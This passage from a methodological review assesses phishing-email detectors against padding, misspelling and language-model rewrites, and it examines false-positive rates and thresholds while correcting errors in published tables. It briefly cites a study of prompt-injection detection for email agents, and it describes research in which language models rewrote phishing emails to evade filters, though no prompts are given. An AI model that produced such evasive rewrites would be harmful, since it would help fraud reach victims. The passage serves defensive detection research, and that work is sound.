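The defence restores recall almost to its original level in the first two rows but adds only about five points in the third. The third row has so many damaged words that the corrector probably leaves more of them wrong or turns them into different words. The attacks also didn't account for the corrector, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

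The other classifiers are harder to judge, partly because the published tables contain errors. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, has identical results for two different attacks. One recovery rate is listed as 71.79%, but the counts are 14 out of 25, or 56%. The support vector machine is an exception to the general pattern, because after the 30-character attack it recovered 85% of its altered emails with basic cleaning and 78% with spelling correction.

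Spelling correction also changes results on mail that nobody has tampered with. In the tests on later emails, it improved F1 for all five TF-IDF classifiers but lowered it for four of the five that used Word2Vec. With correction, the small neural network using Word2Vec caught 93.1% of phishing instead of 90.1%, but its false-positive rate, estimated from its precision, rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%. A corrector can change names and technical terms, and it erases mistakes that may have been useful evidence. Kulal and colleagues note that poor spelling used to be a common sign of phishing.

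### Different words behind the same failure

A detector that misses a fraudulent message with added or misspelled words fails the invariance test, but that failure doesn't show which words the detector relies on in ordinary mail.

Two linear detectors, both with a bias of −2, can flag the same fraudulent email for different reasons. In one, only the email's alarm words raise the score, contributing 3.5. In the other, the alarm words contribute nothing, and a date and a mailing-list footer contribute 3.5. Both give the email a score (z) of 1.5, so adding harmless words with a total weight of −1.6 would get it past either detector. Padding therefore measures how far the email's score lies above the threshold, not which features put it there.

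The padding may also contain words that identify the corpus it came from. If it comes from Enron mailboxes, a detector trained on Enron might respond to employees' names rather than to the harmless subject matter. Comparing archive text with newly written office prose as padding would help separate these effects.

Misspelling words comes closer to identifying the important ones than adding words does, because it removes specific words. But an automated attack searches for any edits that change the verdict on a particular email. If it succeeds, the classifier relied on some of the altered words, which could be alarm words, markers or ordinary vocabulary. To test the alarm-word view, researchers would have to misspell only the alarm words, then only the same number of other words equally common in the training data, and compare how much performance drops.

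*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* reports a more targeted experiment, which replaced three strings specific to the paper's benchmark, including an email address and a tool name, in 500 attacks. Recall fell from 0.824 to 0.554 for a model based on text and rules, but only from 0.928 to 0.916 for a version that also used relationships between the user's request, the email and the assistant's output. Little else had changed, so the drop can be traced to those three strings. The equivalent test for a phishing detector would replace a company name or a list footer and leave the rest of the email unchanged.

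## Whether a reworded email with the same request is still caught

A language model can replace nearly every sentence of a fraudulent email while keeping the request. Checking whether a detector still catches the rewritten email is a harder test than padding or misspelling, which leave most of the text intact. Three experiments have tested trained detectors this way, and their results seem to disagree. Liu and Stirewalt's detector missed forty times as many phishing emails after rewriting as before. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, a logistic regression model with TF-IDF features missed about 5% of the original phishing emails and up to 23% of the rewrites. In Hakim and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of model caught slightly more of the rewritten phishing emails than of the human-written ones.

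### What a missed rewrite can mean

Liu and Stirewalt interpreted the drop in recall from 99.70% to 88.00% as a sign that such detectors rely more on phishing vocabulary than on intent. That interpretation depends on every rewrite still being a phishing email, and they report no check for this in the poster.

A model asked to rewrite an email in a professional tone may drop a demand or soften it into general information, and the detector would then be right to deliver the message. If 5 of every 100 rewrites had lost their request and the detector delivered all 5, it would have caught 88 of the remaining 95 frauds, or 92.6%. Lost requests could explain the whole fall in the detection rate only if nearly 12% of the rewrites had lost theirs. The merged public collections also include honest advertisements in the phishing class, and a polished version of one is a newsletter that never contained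 a deceptive request.

The lack of a control test on rewritten legitimate emails also leaves two explanations open. The detector may have learned to associate smooth prose with legitimate email, so that rewriting lowers every email's score by a similar amount. In that case, a lower threshold would recover most of the loss. Or rewriting may lower only the scores of phishing emails, so that they now rank among the legitimate ones. Neither explanation requires the detector to have relied on alarm words in particular.

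### A table with two columns swapped

The rewrites in *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) aimed more specifically to keep the request but avoid the standard signs of alarm. In a second version, the researchers also showed GPT-4o three phishing emails alongside rewrites they had written to get past detectors.

They tested the reworded emails on six filters. They sent the messages to Gmail test accounts and noted which landed in the spam folder. For Proofpoint, a commercial product, they counted the messages it quarantined. The other filters were SpamAssassin and three TF-IDF models trained on 1,500 emails. One test set had 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones from a Nazario dataset, and the other had 400 of each from a Nigerian Fraud dataset.

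The published recall of naive Bayes on the Nazario set is 94.43% for the originals, 87.21% for rewrites made from instructions alone and 75.44% for rewrites made with examples. The counts behind these percentages can't be right as labelled:

| Test | "True positives" | "True negatives" | "False positives" | "False negatives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 559 | 567 | 41 | 33 |
| Rewrites, instructions only | 559 | 518 | 41 | 82 |
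| Rewrites, with examples | 559 | 418 | 41 | 182 |

True positives and false negatives should add up to 600, the number of phishing emails, but here they add up to 592, 641 and 741. The experiment also rewrote only the phishing emails, yet the number of phishing emails caught stays at 559 however they are rewritten, while the number of legitimate emails classified correctly falls by 149.

Both problems disappear if the labels on the first two columns are swapped. Each class then adds up to 600 in every row. The same correction works in every table for both datasets, except for one Proofpoint row that is one email short. It changes the study's precision, recall and F1 but not its accuracy, which is calculated from the sum of the two columns.

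On this reading, naive Bayes caught 567 of the 600 original phishing emails (94.5%), 518 of the first set of rewrites (86.3%) and 418 of the second (69.7%). This drop in recall is steeper than the published one. The table below gives recall for all six filters, calculated from the counts in the same way, so the percentages are not the study's own.

| Filter | Nazario: originals | Instructions only | With examples | Nigerian Fraud: originals | Instructions only | With examples |
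|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 99.0% | 87.8% | 87.3% |
| Proofpoint | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% | 99.8% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 90.8% | 77.5% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 85.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 86.3% | 69.7% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Support vector machine | 92.5% | 88.8% | 70.2% | 97.5% | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 83.8% | 81.8% |

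Detection fell in every row, as the alarm-word view predicts, but the filters still caught between 84% and 93% of the rewrites made from instructions alone. They therefore didn't need the standard alarm words to catch most of these emails. They probably relied heavily on other vocabulary. The researchers found that the rewrites used words such as "credentials" and "confirmation", and that "login" remained common.

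The examples made a large difference on the Nazario set and very little on the Nigerian one, where Proofpoint caught three more emails. The kind of fraud may explain this, since an account notice can be reworded as a routine service message with the same link, while an advance-fee letter has to keep some version of its unlikely story. Length may also matter, because the Nazario emails had at most 350 characters, or about 60 words, so a few replacements could remove much of the evidence.

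The three established filters lost about as much as some of the trained models. These filters can use more than the text, but the experiment gave them little else to use. The researchers kept the original sender information in the emails but delivered them to their own test accounts, so the filters probably lacked the sending history that a real campaign would have had. The tests also used the products as they were in 2024.

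As in Liu and Stirewalt's experiment, nobody rewrote the legitimate emails, so the number of false alarms is the same before and after rewriting. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4o's style would also lower the scores of legitimate emails.

### Rewrites that keep their tone

Hakim and colleagues trained several detectors on the human-written emails in DataPhish and then tested them on phishing that language models had rewritten. As a control, they tested the detectors on new human-written phishing. No test email was a version of an email in the training set. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of legitimate mail, using only the human-written source.

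| Detector | Recall, human-written phishing | Recall, model-written phishing | False-positive rate, human-written test | False-positive rate, model-written test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 89.8% | 91.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Logistic regression, embeddings | 91.6% | 92.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to phishing minus similarity to legitimate mail, embeddings | 92.5% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
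| Similarity to known phishing, embeddings | 87.6% | 87.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to known phishing, TF-IDF | 44.0% | 27.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Four of the five detectors did no worse on the reworded emails. The small gain for TF-IDF with logistic regression shouldn't be taken as an improvement, because its false-positive rate also rose. The false-positive rates may also show whether the language models' writing style causes false alarms on honest mail, which the other two experiments left open. Hakim and colleagues don't say clearly whether the legitimate test emails were rewritten, but the rates differ between the two tests, and DataPhish contains model-written versions of its legitimate mail. If the test used those versions, the models' style caused few extra false alarms.

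*Constructing and Benchmarking*, which describes the January 2026 release that Hakim and colleagues used, reports that the language models that rewrote the emails had to preserve each email's meaning, intent and emotion, and leave names, numbers, dates, file names and web addresses unchanged. The dataset's makers chose these requirements by examining 20 emails and asking three language models what should stay fixed. They then produced most of the rewrites with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, and the rest with a wide selection of other models.

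An urgent email in DataPhish should still be urgent after rewriting, though perhaps in other words. Hakim and colleagues therefore tested a change in wording without a change in tone, whereas *Next-Generation Phishing* deliberately changed the tone. The results are compatible because a detector can catch a reworded threat and still miss the same request once the threat is removed.

### Why one word-count detector survived and another did not

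One of the two TF-IDF detectors in the table kept its recall, while the other's fell by more than a third. Both take the same words as input, so the difference comes from how they process them.

Logistic regression adds up weights learned from all the phishing and legitimate mail. The other detector compares the new email's TF-IDF values with those of every known phishing email and combines the three closest matches, with extra weight on the closest. Its score uses no legitimate mail and is high only if the email shares much of its vocabulary with particular earlier phishing emails.

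Suppose a detector flags emails whose cosine similarity to a known phishing email is above 0.50. A fraudulent email and the known email each contain eight words with equal TF-IDF values, and they share five: "password", "mailbox", "link", "urgent" and "suspended". Their similarity is 5/8, or 0.63, so the detector flags the fraudulent email. A rewrite replaces "urgent" and "suspended" with "update" and "details", which the known email doesn't contain. The similarity falls to 3/8, or 0.38, and the detector misses the email.

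For logistic regression, suppose that the bias is −2 and that "password", "mailbox" and "link" together contribute 3.0. "Urgent" and "suspended" contribute another 1.1, which gives z = 2.1 and a score of 0.89. After the rewrite, those two words are gone, but "update" and "details" contribute 0.6 because other phishing emails in the training data contained them. The total is z = 1.6 and the score 0.83, so the email is still flagged. (All these numbers are invented.)

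Replacing words weakens a direct match with an old email more than it weakens a score that adds up general tendencies. Embeddings make matching less sensitive to rewording because they tend to give similar lists of numbers to texts with similar content. That is why similarity to known phishing held steady at about 88% with embeddings.

Logistic regression passed the rewriting test even though it only counts words and two-word phrases. Passing therefore doesn't show that a detector detects intent. If a transformer detector passed the same test, its recall wouldn't show that it had used the request either.

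### Explanations for the disagreement

*Next-Generation Phishing* and Hakim and colleagues' study both use logistic regression with TF-IDF features, so their results can be compared fairly closely. The amount of training data doesn't explain why the results are opposite. The earlier model was trained on 1,500 emails, and the DataPhish training portion has about 1,450 human-written ones, a quarter of its 3,152 phishing and 2,660 legitimate emails, because each email appears in four versions.

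Leakage could explain part of the disagreement. *Next-Generation Phishing* trained and tested its models on different subsets of the same datasets, but describes no procedure for keeping near-copies of training emails out of the test set. Suppose half of the original phishing emails in the test set had near-copies in the training set, and the detector caught all of those and 88% of the rest. Its recall on the originals would be 94%. Rewriting removes the resemblance to the copies, so recall on the rewrites might drop to 88% even if the detector handled rewritten phishing as well as any other new phishing. Hakim and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rewrites with human-written phishing that was equally new to the detector.

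Leakage in this narrow sense can't explain why Gmail, Proofpoint and SpamAssassin did worse on the reworded emails, because the researchers didn't train those filters. But Nazario's emails have been public for years, and the filters may have processed emails from the same campaigns before.

Differences in thresholds are a less promising explanation. On the Nazario set, the three trained models flagged between 6.8% and 9.7% of the legitimate mail, by the corrected counts, while Hakim and colleagues' logistic regression flagged about 1%. The logistic regression kept its recall even though its stricter threshold would be expected to make it more likely to miss reworded emails. The detectors in *Next-Generation Phishing* may still have had a threshold problem, if they scored the rewrites as more suspicious than most legitimate mail. Hakim and colleagues cite a study of a related task, telling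 model-written from human-written phishing, in which detectors lost 28 points of F1 on average when the rewriting model changed. The detectors' AUROC stayed above 0.96, and new thresholds recovered most of the loss.

The detectors may also have relied on words that the rewriting left unchanged, which in DataPhish included every web address. Hakim and colleagues replaced personal names, dates and long numbers with placeholders before giving the text to any detector, but they kept brand names and the main parts of links. A TF-IDF model could still use a brand name or a telling word in a web address after the surrounding prose had changed. The rewrites in *Next-Generation Phishing* also kept each email's topic, and the filters still caught most of them, which suggests that topic words helped there too.

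The most obvious difference between the two studies is still their instructions about tone. Recall fell in *Next-Generation Phishing*, where the rewriters removed alarm, and held in DataPhish, where they preserved it. This supports a limited version of the alarm-word view, in which such words matter for a minority of verdicts. The studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show reliably how large that minority is. A clean test would have one language model rewrite the same phishing and legitimate emails twice, once preserving the tone and once neutralising it, and run the same detectors on both versions.

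### More frauds caught and more honest mail flagged

A fourth experiment shows how misleading recall can be. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on human-written mail and tested them on a set that included phishing generated by commercial language models. Five of the detectors were variants of the LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. A BiLSTM reads the text in both directions. The final version used distillation, in which a BiLSTM learned partly by imitating the scores of MobileBERT, a small transformer.

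The study reports accuracy, precision and recall but no false-positive rates. Those three figures imply that about 46% of the emails were phishing, and they make it possible to estimate the values in the last two columns.

| Detector trained on human-written mail | Recall, human-written test | Recall, model-written test | Estimated false-positive rate, human-written test | Estimated false-positive rate, model-written test |
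|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | 96.5% | 11% | 33% |
| BiLSTM | 89.3% | 97.4% | 9% | 39% |
| Distilled BiLSTM | 97.2% | 98.3% | 2% | 18% |

All three detectors had higher recall on the model-written phishing, but they also flagged far more legitimate mail by mistake. Something about the second test set increased the scores of both phishing and legitimate mail, so the higher recall doesn't show that the detectors recognised the request behind the new wording. The results look more like a misplaced threshold, though the detectors may also have become somewhat worse at ranking phishing above legitimate mail. The legitimate mail must have differed between the two tests for the false-positive rate to change so much. The study's data include 6,242 model-written legitimate emails, which may explain the change.

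Filtering the phishing emails probably raised recall too. Eskandarian and colleagues had a language model score each generated email for signs such as urgency, threatened consequences and suspicious links, and used the scores to remove weak examples, so the remaining emails were likely to be recognisable as phishing. *Next-Generation Phishing* instead asked for emails that hid such signs.

Eskandarian and colleagues also compared TF-IDF vectors and found that the generated phishing was closer to legitimate mail than the original phishing. They took this as a sign that it would be harder to detect, but the LSTM detectors caught more of it. This fits the example of the two TF-IDF detectors. An email can share more vocabulary with legitimate mail overall and still contain the words that a detector weighs most heavily.

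Larger models also lost accuracy on the model-written set. Five fine-tuned transformers, including DeBERTa and ModernBERT, were 98.9% to 99.3% accurate on human-written mail but 87.3% to 93.0% accurate on model-written mail. Accuracy counts both missed frauds and false alarms as errors, so these figures don't show which increased.

### Retraining on rewrites

One remedy is to add rewritten phishing to the training data. *Next-Generation Phishing* tested this with two versions of a 5,000-email dataset, one with rewrites by GPT-4 and the other with rewrites by Llama 3. The researchers trained their three TF-IDF models on these and on the traditional data, then tested them on rewritten phishing. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.9% for logistic regression and 10.4% for naive Bayes. The support vector machine gained 12.9% and reached 94.4%.

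All the test emails were phishing, so accuracy here is just recall, and a detector that flagged every email would have scored 100%. We can't tell from this experiment whether the retrained models became better at separating fraud from honest mail or more likely to flag polished prose.

There is good reason to suspect that a classifier retrained on reworded phishing still relies on surface vocabulary. If a language model rewrites only the phishing emails, its typical wording appears in that class and not in the legitimate one. A greeting the model often uses then predicts the phishing label as reliably as "enron" predicts legitimate mail in the old collections. Retraining on such data can remove one lexical shortcut but introduce a new dataset artefact.

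The five-word detector from the beginning missed a rewrite that asked the recipient to confirm sign-in details. Suppose retraining on similar rewrites adds three weights, +1.1 for "confirm", +1.2 for "sign-in" and +0.9 for "details". The missed email now has z = −2 + 3.2 = 1.2 and a score of 0.77, so the detector flags it. A bank's reminder that it will never ask anyone to confirm sign-in details gets the same score. Retraining has added to the detector's vocabulary without helping it recognise the request, so a third wording of the fraud, with none of the eight words, still scores 0.12.

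Lowd and Meek found something similar in 2005, when retraining restored their filters' performance against padding drawn from the same word lists. Retraining can cover a word list more easily than all the ways to reword an email, but the comparison suggests that a convincing test of retraining should use rewrites by a model that supplied none of the training data, and should include honest mail by that model.

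Eskandarian and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained some detectors only on the generated set and ran them on human-written mail. The plain LSTM caught 90.3% of the phishing in held-out generated mail, but only 45.1% of the human-written phishing. A BiLSTM with attention fell from 95.0% to 63.0%. If these detectors had learned to recognise fraudulent requests, their detection rates shouldn't have fallen so far when the writer changed, although the two sets may also have contained different kinds of fraud.

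The distilled BiLSTM caught 98.2% of human-written phishing, but its estimated false-positive rate rose from about 4% to 17%, so some of that recall came from flagging more mail in general. It still separated the classes better than the version without distillation, which caught 63.0% with an estimated false-positive rate of 6%. Starting from a model with broad language training appears to help a detector apply what it has learned from one style of writing to another. But this isn't evidence that the detector recognizes the request, since embeddings can match paraphrases by topic alone.

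When Eskandarian and colleagues trained the distilled detector on both kinds of mail, its recall was 95.4% and its precision 98.0%. They tested it on the same mixture, so the result shows that a small detector can learn both styles at once, but not how it would handle a third style.

*PEEK* tries to make generated training data more varied. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 to write phishing emails and has ChatGPT discard those that don't read as phishing. It then looks for unusual topics in the remaining emails and uses them in the next round of generation. The resulting emails use less urgent language than older phishing. According to the paper, adding them to the training data raised detectors' accuracy to over 88%, but accuracy under adversarial attack stayed at 70%, so attacks still caused many errors. The filtering may be a limitation, because the emails that ChatGPT fails to recognise as phishing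 could include some of the best-disguised frauds.

Hakim and colleagues' results suggest that training on rewrites isn't always necessary. In their human-to-model test, the detectors trained only on human-written mail, with no rewrites, and logistic regression with TF-IDF caught 91.7% of the model-written phishing. In another experiment, it trained on all four versions of the DataPhish emails and caught 85.7% of the phishing in a mixed test set. This doesn't show that the extra rewrites did harm, because the test sets differed and the thresholds were chosen differently. But there is no sign of the large benefit that *Next-Generation Phishing* reports. Paraphrases with the same tone and the same names may add little that a word-count model can use, which would explain the result.

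Hakim and colleagues added up to 50 recent phishing emails to the collection that their similarity detector searches, after excluding near-copies of the test emails. Recall rose by less than one percentage point. They suggest that the emails the detector still missed resembled none of the added ones.

An experiment could test whether retraining taught a detector more than a rewriter's style. One language model would rewrite both the phishing and the honest mail used for training, and a different model would rewrite both classes of the test mail. If recall rose on the second model's phishing with no increase in false alarms on its honest mail, the detector would have learned something that carries over between writers. A wider vocabulary could still produce that result, as the success of plain logistic regression on DataPhish shows. The test would also need honest emails that use the fraud's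 new vocabulary, such as an IT department's notice about confirming sign-in details through the company's usual portal.

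## Whether ordinary email that uses alarming words is flagged

Many legitimate emails, such as an IT department's notice about sign-in details, share wording with phishing. How often each kind of mail uses alarm words determines whether a detector should treat them as evidence.

### How often phishing sounds alarming

*Phishing Codebook* classified 503 emails from Nazario's inbox, about 72 from each year between 2015 and 2021. Its coders called an email urgent if it mentioned a deadline, an expiry date or other time pressure, and threatening if it explicitly mentioned a loss or another bad consequence. They found urgency in 35.19% of the emails and threats in 44.33%. Since 142 emails contained both, about 245, or 49%, contained neither.

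Some of the calm phishing emails imitated WeTransfer, a file-sharing service, and invited the recipient to get some files. A detector could still catch many calm emails by their vocabulary. In the coders' short descriptions of what the emails asked for, "account" appears 142 times and "verify" 46 times.

These figures cover only phishing emails. A cue found in 35% of phishing emails is strong evidence of phishing if 1% of legitimate emails contain it, and no evidence if 35% do.

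In *Phishing Email Detection Using Inputs From Artificial Intelligence*, Mithün, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) annotated 940 phishing and ordinary emails, of which 336 came from Enron, 174 from a collection of fraud letters and 430 from colleagues' inboxes. They marked 32 indicators, such as urgent tone and requests to click a link, and called them weak because many occur in both kinds of email.

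Even their annotators often disagreed about urgency. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between annotators was 0.87 for requests to click a link but only 0.53 for urgent tone. If each annotator marks 10% of sentences as urgent, a kappa of 0.53 means that each confirms only about 58% of the other's urgent sentences. In *Phishing Codebook*, coders looked for explicit time pressure and reached 0.80. Rates of urgency from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

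The themes that Park and colleagues found in their 2.9 million phishing emails suggest that only a minority are about account trouble. Account problems made up 12.9% of the emails and extortion 0.7%, while promotions, romance and rewards together made up 43.1%. The study didn't measure urgency, though, and a fake promotion can be urgent too. Older account emails in Nazario's collection often mentioned mailboxes and servers, whereas recent ones mention cloud storage, photos and deleted files, which makes them more like the storage warnings that real companies send.

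In many emails, the alarming part is in an attachment or image rather than the message text. In 79.0% of emails with a PDF, the request appeared only in the PDF. Some had only the recipient's name in the body. Of the 188,821 emails with images, 43.5% had no request in the text, and just over half of those had it in an image. Calendar invitations mostly repeated the message text. A text classifier could catch the nearly empty messages only by treating short cover notes as suspicious, but people also send many legitimate ones.

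### Matched emails from an invented company

NEST-Phish allows a closer comparison because its legitimate and fraudulent emails concern the same events. Winokur and colleagues invented an energy company called Nebulon and had ChatGPT 5.2 write the emails in pairs. Both emails in a pair might discuss a payroll adjustment or a shared document in a similar tone. The researchers reviewed and edited each pair before asking for the next. They let some legitimate emails contain deadlines, generic greetings or outside senders so that none of these features would reveal which emails were fraudulent.

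The dataset started with 169 emails, of which 23 were removed because they were confusing for reasons unrelated to realistic difficulty. The final set has 77 legitimate and 69 phishing emails on 17 workplace themes, each labelled for six cues. The last column of the table is the phishing rate divided by the legitimate rate.

| Cue | Legitimate | Phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent language | 10.4% | 62.3% | 6.0 |
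| Request for personal information | 6.5% | 31.9% | 4.9 |
| External sender | 18.2% | 73.9% | 4.1 |
| Generic greeting | 45.5% | 60.9% | 1.3 |
| Link | 51.9% | 66.7% | 1.3 |
| Attachment | 24.7% | 27.5% | 1.1 |

Urgent language has the highest ratio of the six cues. A rule that flagged every urgent email and nothing else would catch 62.3% of the phishing emails, wrongly flag 10.4% of the legitimate ones, and classify 76.7% of all emails correctly. Flagging every email from an external sender instead would be slightly more accurate, at 78.1%, but would raise more false alarms. Requests for personal information come closest to showing what the sender wants, but they appear in fewer than a third of the phishing emails.

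The ratio shows how much a cue should change a detector's estimate:

odds of phishing with the cue = odds before seeing it × ratio

If one email in 100 is phishing, the odds that an email is phishing are 1 to 99. Urgent language raises them to 6 to 99, a probability of about 5.7%, so about 94% of urgent emails would still be legitimate. A detector can reasonably give "urgent" a positive weight, but it needs much more evidence before it flags an email.

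Winokur and colleagues adjusted the frequency of cues to resemble that of an earlier set of 40 emails they had made, so the 10.4% isn't an estimate of how much real office mail is urgent.

### How people and classifiers judged them

Thirty participants took a short course on the signs of phishing, including urgent or threatening language, and then judged all the emails. They mistook 11.2% of the legitimate emails for phishing and correctly identified 74.7% of the phishing ones.

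Winokur and colleagues also counted how many of the six cues each email contained. Each extra cue reduced the odds that a participant would judge a legitimate email correctly by about 32%, so three more cues would lower a 90% chance of a correct answer to about 74%. For phishing emails, each extra cue raised the odds of a correct answer by about 50%. However, the count weights a link and a threat equally, and only eight legitimate emails had three or more cues.

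Alarming subjects didn't necessarily mislead people. People judged legitimate account and security notices correctly 91.9% of the time, slightly above their average, compared with 86.7% for legitimate billing emails and 77.8% for legitimate surveys and prize promotions. These categories contain only nine, eight and three emails respectively.

For the automated tests, Winokur and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a random forest, first on the six cue labels and then on TF-IDF features. The false-positive rates below are estimated from the published accuracy and recall.

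| Classifier and input | Accuracy | Recall | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, six cues | 77.4% | 71.0% | 17% |
| Random forest, six cues | 75.4% | 70.5% | 20% |
| Logistic regression, text | 75.3% | 54.8% | 6% |
| Random forest, text | 95.9% | 94.3% | 3% |

With text as input, logistic regression was slightly less accurate than the simple urgency rule. The random forest did far better and raised only about two false alarms. Even if both were urgent, it delivered six of the eight urgent legitimate emails, so it can't have been flagging all urgent email. Logistic regression raised about five false alarms, which could all have been urgent. Winokur and colleagues don't break down the classifiers' errors by cue, but they have released the emails and cue labels, so anyone could.

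Eight emails are too few to establish an error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 31% of urgent legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all eight correctly.

### What the random forest may have noticed

A random forest that reaches 96% after training on about 131 emails may be relying on cues that are easier to detect than intent. The text it received included the sender's address, so it could learn which domains belonged to Nebulon. The designers also gave some phishing emails links beginning with "http" instead of "https", imitation domain names and odd attachment names. These would be fair evidence of fraud in a real mailbox, but in a small designed dataset a few of them may be enough to predict the label.

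ChatGPT may also have given the two kinds of email different styles, a risk that also applies to E-PhishLLM. Winokur and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's tendencies may remain after editing.

Matching the pairs removes one common artefact, because a word like "payroll" appears in both classes. It may also have made the task harder for logistic regression. The cross-validation kept the class proportions similar but, as described, didn't keep pairs together. If the legitimate half of a pair was in the training set, its topic words would push the model towards labelling the phishing half in the test set as legitimate. Repeating the test without senders, links and file names would show how well the forest could classify the emails from their prose alone.

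### A 1% limit that produced 20% false alarms

NEST-Phish is too small to test the very low false-positive rates that a working filter needs. Hakim and colleagues tested such rates on more mail, though they didn't select it for its tone. They trained detectors on phishing mail from Nazario and legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of SpamAssassin's legitimate mail. They then applied the detectors to DataPhish 2025.

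The TF-IDF detector flagged 22.9% of the legitimate DataPhish emails, and logistic regression on embeddings flagged 20.2%. At an organisation that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, these rates would produce 2,290 and 2,020 false alarms instead of 100. The detectors still flagged 13.6% and 8.9%, respectively, when the threshold was raised above the score of every legitimate email in the validation set.

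The result depended heavily on which legitimate mail the detectors had learned from. The last column is for CyberCane, Hakim and colleagues' own detector.

| Source of older legitimate mail | TF-IDF | Embeddings | CyberCane |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| CEAS | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

Ling-Spam's legitimate mail comes from a single academic mailing list and varies so little that almost any office email differs from what a detector trained on it has learned to classify as legitimate. Hakim and colleagues think CEAS worked best because its mail is more varied.

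DataPhish's legitimate mail isn't unusually hard to classify in itself. When Hakim and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of DataPhish, the false-positive rates were 0.8% for TF-IDF and 1.6% for embeddings. Detectors trained on DataPhish also stayed within the 1% limit on average when tested on the older collections.

### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold

These false alarms could occur because the classifier ranks messages poorly or because its threshold is in the wrong place. If the threshold is the only problem, a better one should remove most of the false alarms with little loss of recall.

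Hakim and colleagues used DataPhish's labels to choose new thresholds, which let them distinguish these problems. An administrator couldn't do this in practice, but it shows what each detector could achieve with its existing scores.

| Detector | Recall at the old threshold | Recall at a true 10% false-positive rate | Recall at a true 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 98.2% | 92.6% | 85.2% |
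| Logistic regression, embeddings | 99.7% | 98.8% | 86.7% |

The embedding detector could have halved its false-alarm rate, from 20.2% to 10%, and lost less than one percentage point of recall, which is good evidence that its threshold was misplaced. Reducing the rate to 5% would have lost much more recall, which is consistent with the weaker ranking that both detectors showed at a strict 1% limit.

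The threshold was fragile partly because it depended on a handful of unusual emails from one old collection, SpamAssassin. Each validation set had about 409 legitimate emails, and a 1% false-positive limit allowed only four of them to score above the threshold. Across five random splits, the TF-IDF detector's false-positive rate on DataPhish had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points.

An organisation could try to correct the threshold using its own unlabelled mail. Hakim and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of incoming emails, assumed that the lower curve represented legitimate mail, and set the threshold from that curve. With this threshold, the best conventionally trained detector still flagged 5.0% of legitimate mail on DataPhish when trained on SpamAssassin and 8.3% when trained on CEAS. Among the older collections, the method reduced the best detectors' rates to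 between 0.2% and 3.4%. The method seems worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee that a filter will stay within its limit.

### Similarity to phishing alone

An ordinary classifier learns what legitimate mail looks like from its training collection. If that collection is full of mailing-list discussions, an email can look suspicious simply because it isn't a mailing-list discussion. CyberCane avoids this by comparing each email only with known phishing. If σ₁ is the highest similarity and σ̄ is the average of the three highest, its similarity score is

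n = 0.65 σ₁ + 0.35 σ̄

CyberCane uses its collection of legitimate mail to set the threshold for flagging an email, but not to calculate the email's score. In the main test, it flagged 5.4% of legitimate mail and caught 86.4% of the phishing. That is about a quarter of the other detectors' false alarms, but an organization that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would still have 540 of them flagged. A version that used TF-IDF instead of embeddings flagged a similar share of legitimate mail, 4.5%, but caught only 79.8% of the phishing. The reduction in false alarms therefore came from ignoring legitimate mail when scoring, while the embeddings mainly helped catch more phishing.

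CyberCane is not much better than the two logistic regression detectors at telling phishing from legitimate mail. With ideal thresholds that flagged 5% of legitimate mail, it caught 86.4% of the phishing, compared with 85.2% and 86.7% for the other two. Its main advantage is that a threshold chosen on old mail works better on new mail.

Scoring only by similarity to phishing could be a particular problem for genuine security notices. Phishers copy these notices, so a real one may closely resemble a known phishing email, and CyberCane has no legitimate examples to compare it with. Scoring the email in segments wouldn't fix this, because a segment that looks suspicious may be genuine too.

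CyberCane also has a small set of rules that score alarm words. Phrases such as "password expires" and "verify your account" add two points, and any mention of a password adds another two. An email needs five points for an automatic phishing verdict. A genuine notice gets four points if it reads, "Your password expires on Friday. We will never ask for it by email." It would get the fifth if the company's domain lacked a DMARC record, which tells other mail systems how to treat messages that fail sender checks.

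In the public collections, where the sender checks were switched off, at most 0.1% of emails triggered this path to a phishing verdict. In the main test, the overall false alarm rate was 6.0% without the rules and 5.4% with them. Still, the example shows how a vocabulary rule can penalise a warning about phishing.

### Why the overall rate doesn't isolate tone

The legitimate mail in DataPhish differs from SpamAssassin's in many ways besides urgency, so alarm words may account for little of the jump to more than 20%.

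A rough calculation suggests that urgency probably doesn't explain all of the TF-IDF detector's false positives. If 10.4% of DataPhish's legitimate emails were urgent, as in NEST-Phish, flagging all of them and nothing else would produce a false-positive rate of 10.4%. The detector's rate was 22.9%, so more than half of its false positives would have to be calm emails. This argument is weaker if the true share of urgent mail in DataPhish is higher.

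A filter with a low overall false-positive rate can still flag a large share of legitimate urgent mail. If a tenth of legitimate mail is urgent, a filter that flags one urgent email in ten and no calm ones has an overall false-positive rate of 1%. Customers of a bank or a hospital might then miss some of the messages that most needed a quick response. Hakim and colleagues don't report false positives separately for urgent and calm mail, though DataPhish's emotion labels would allow it.

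### Security alerts and sales offers

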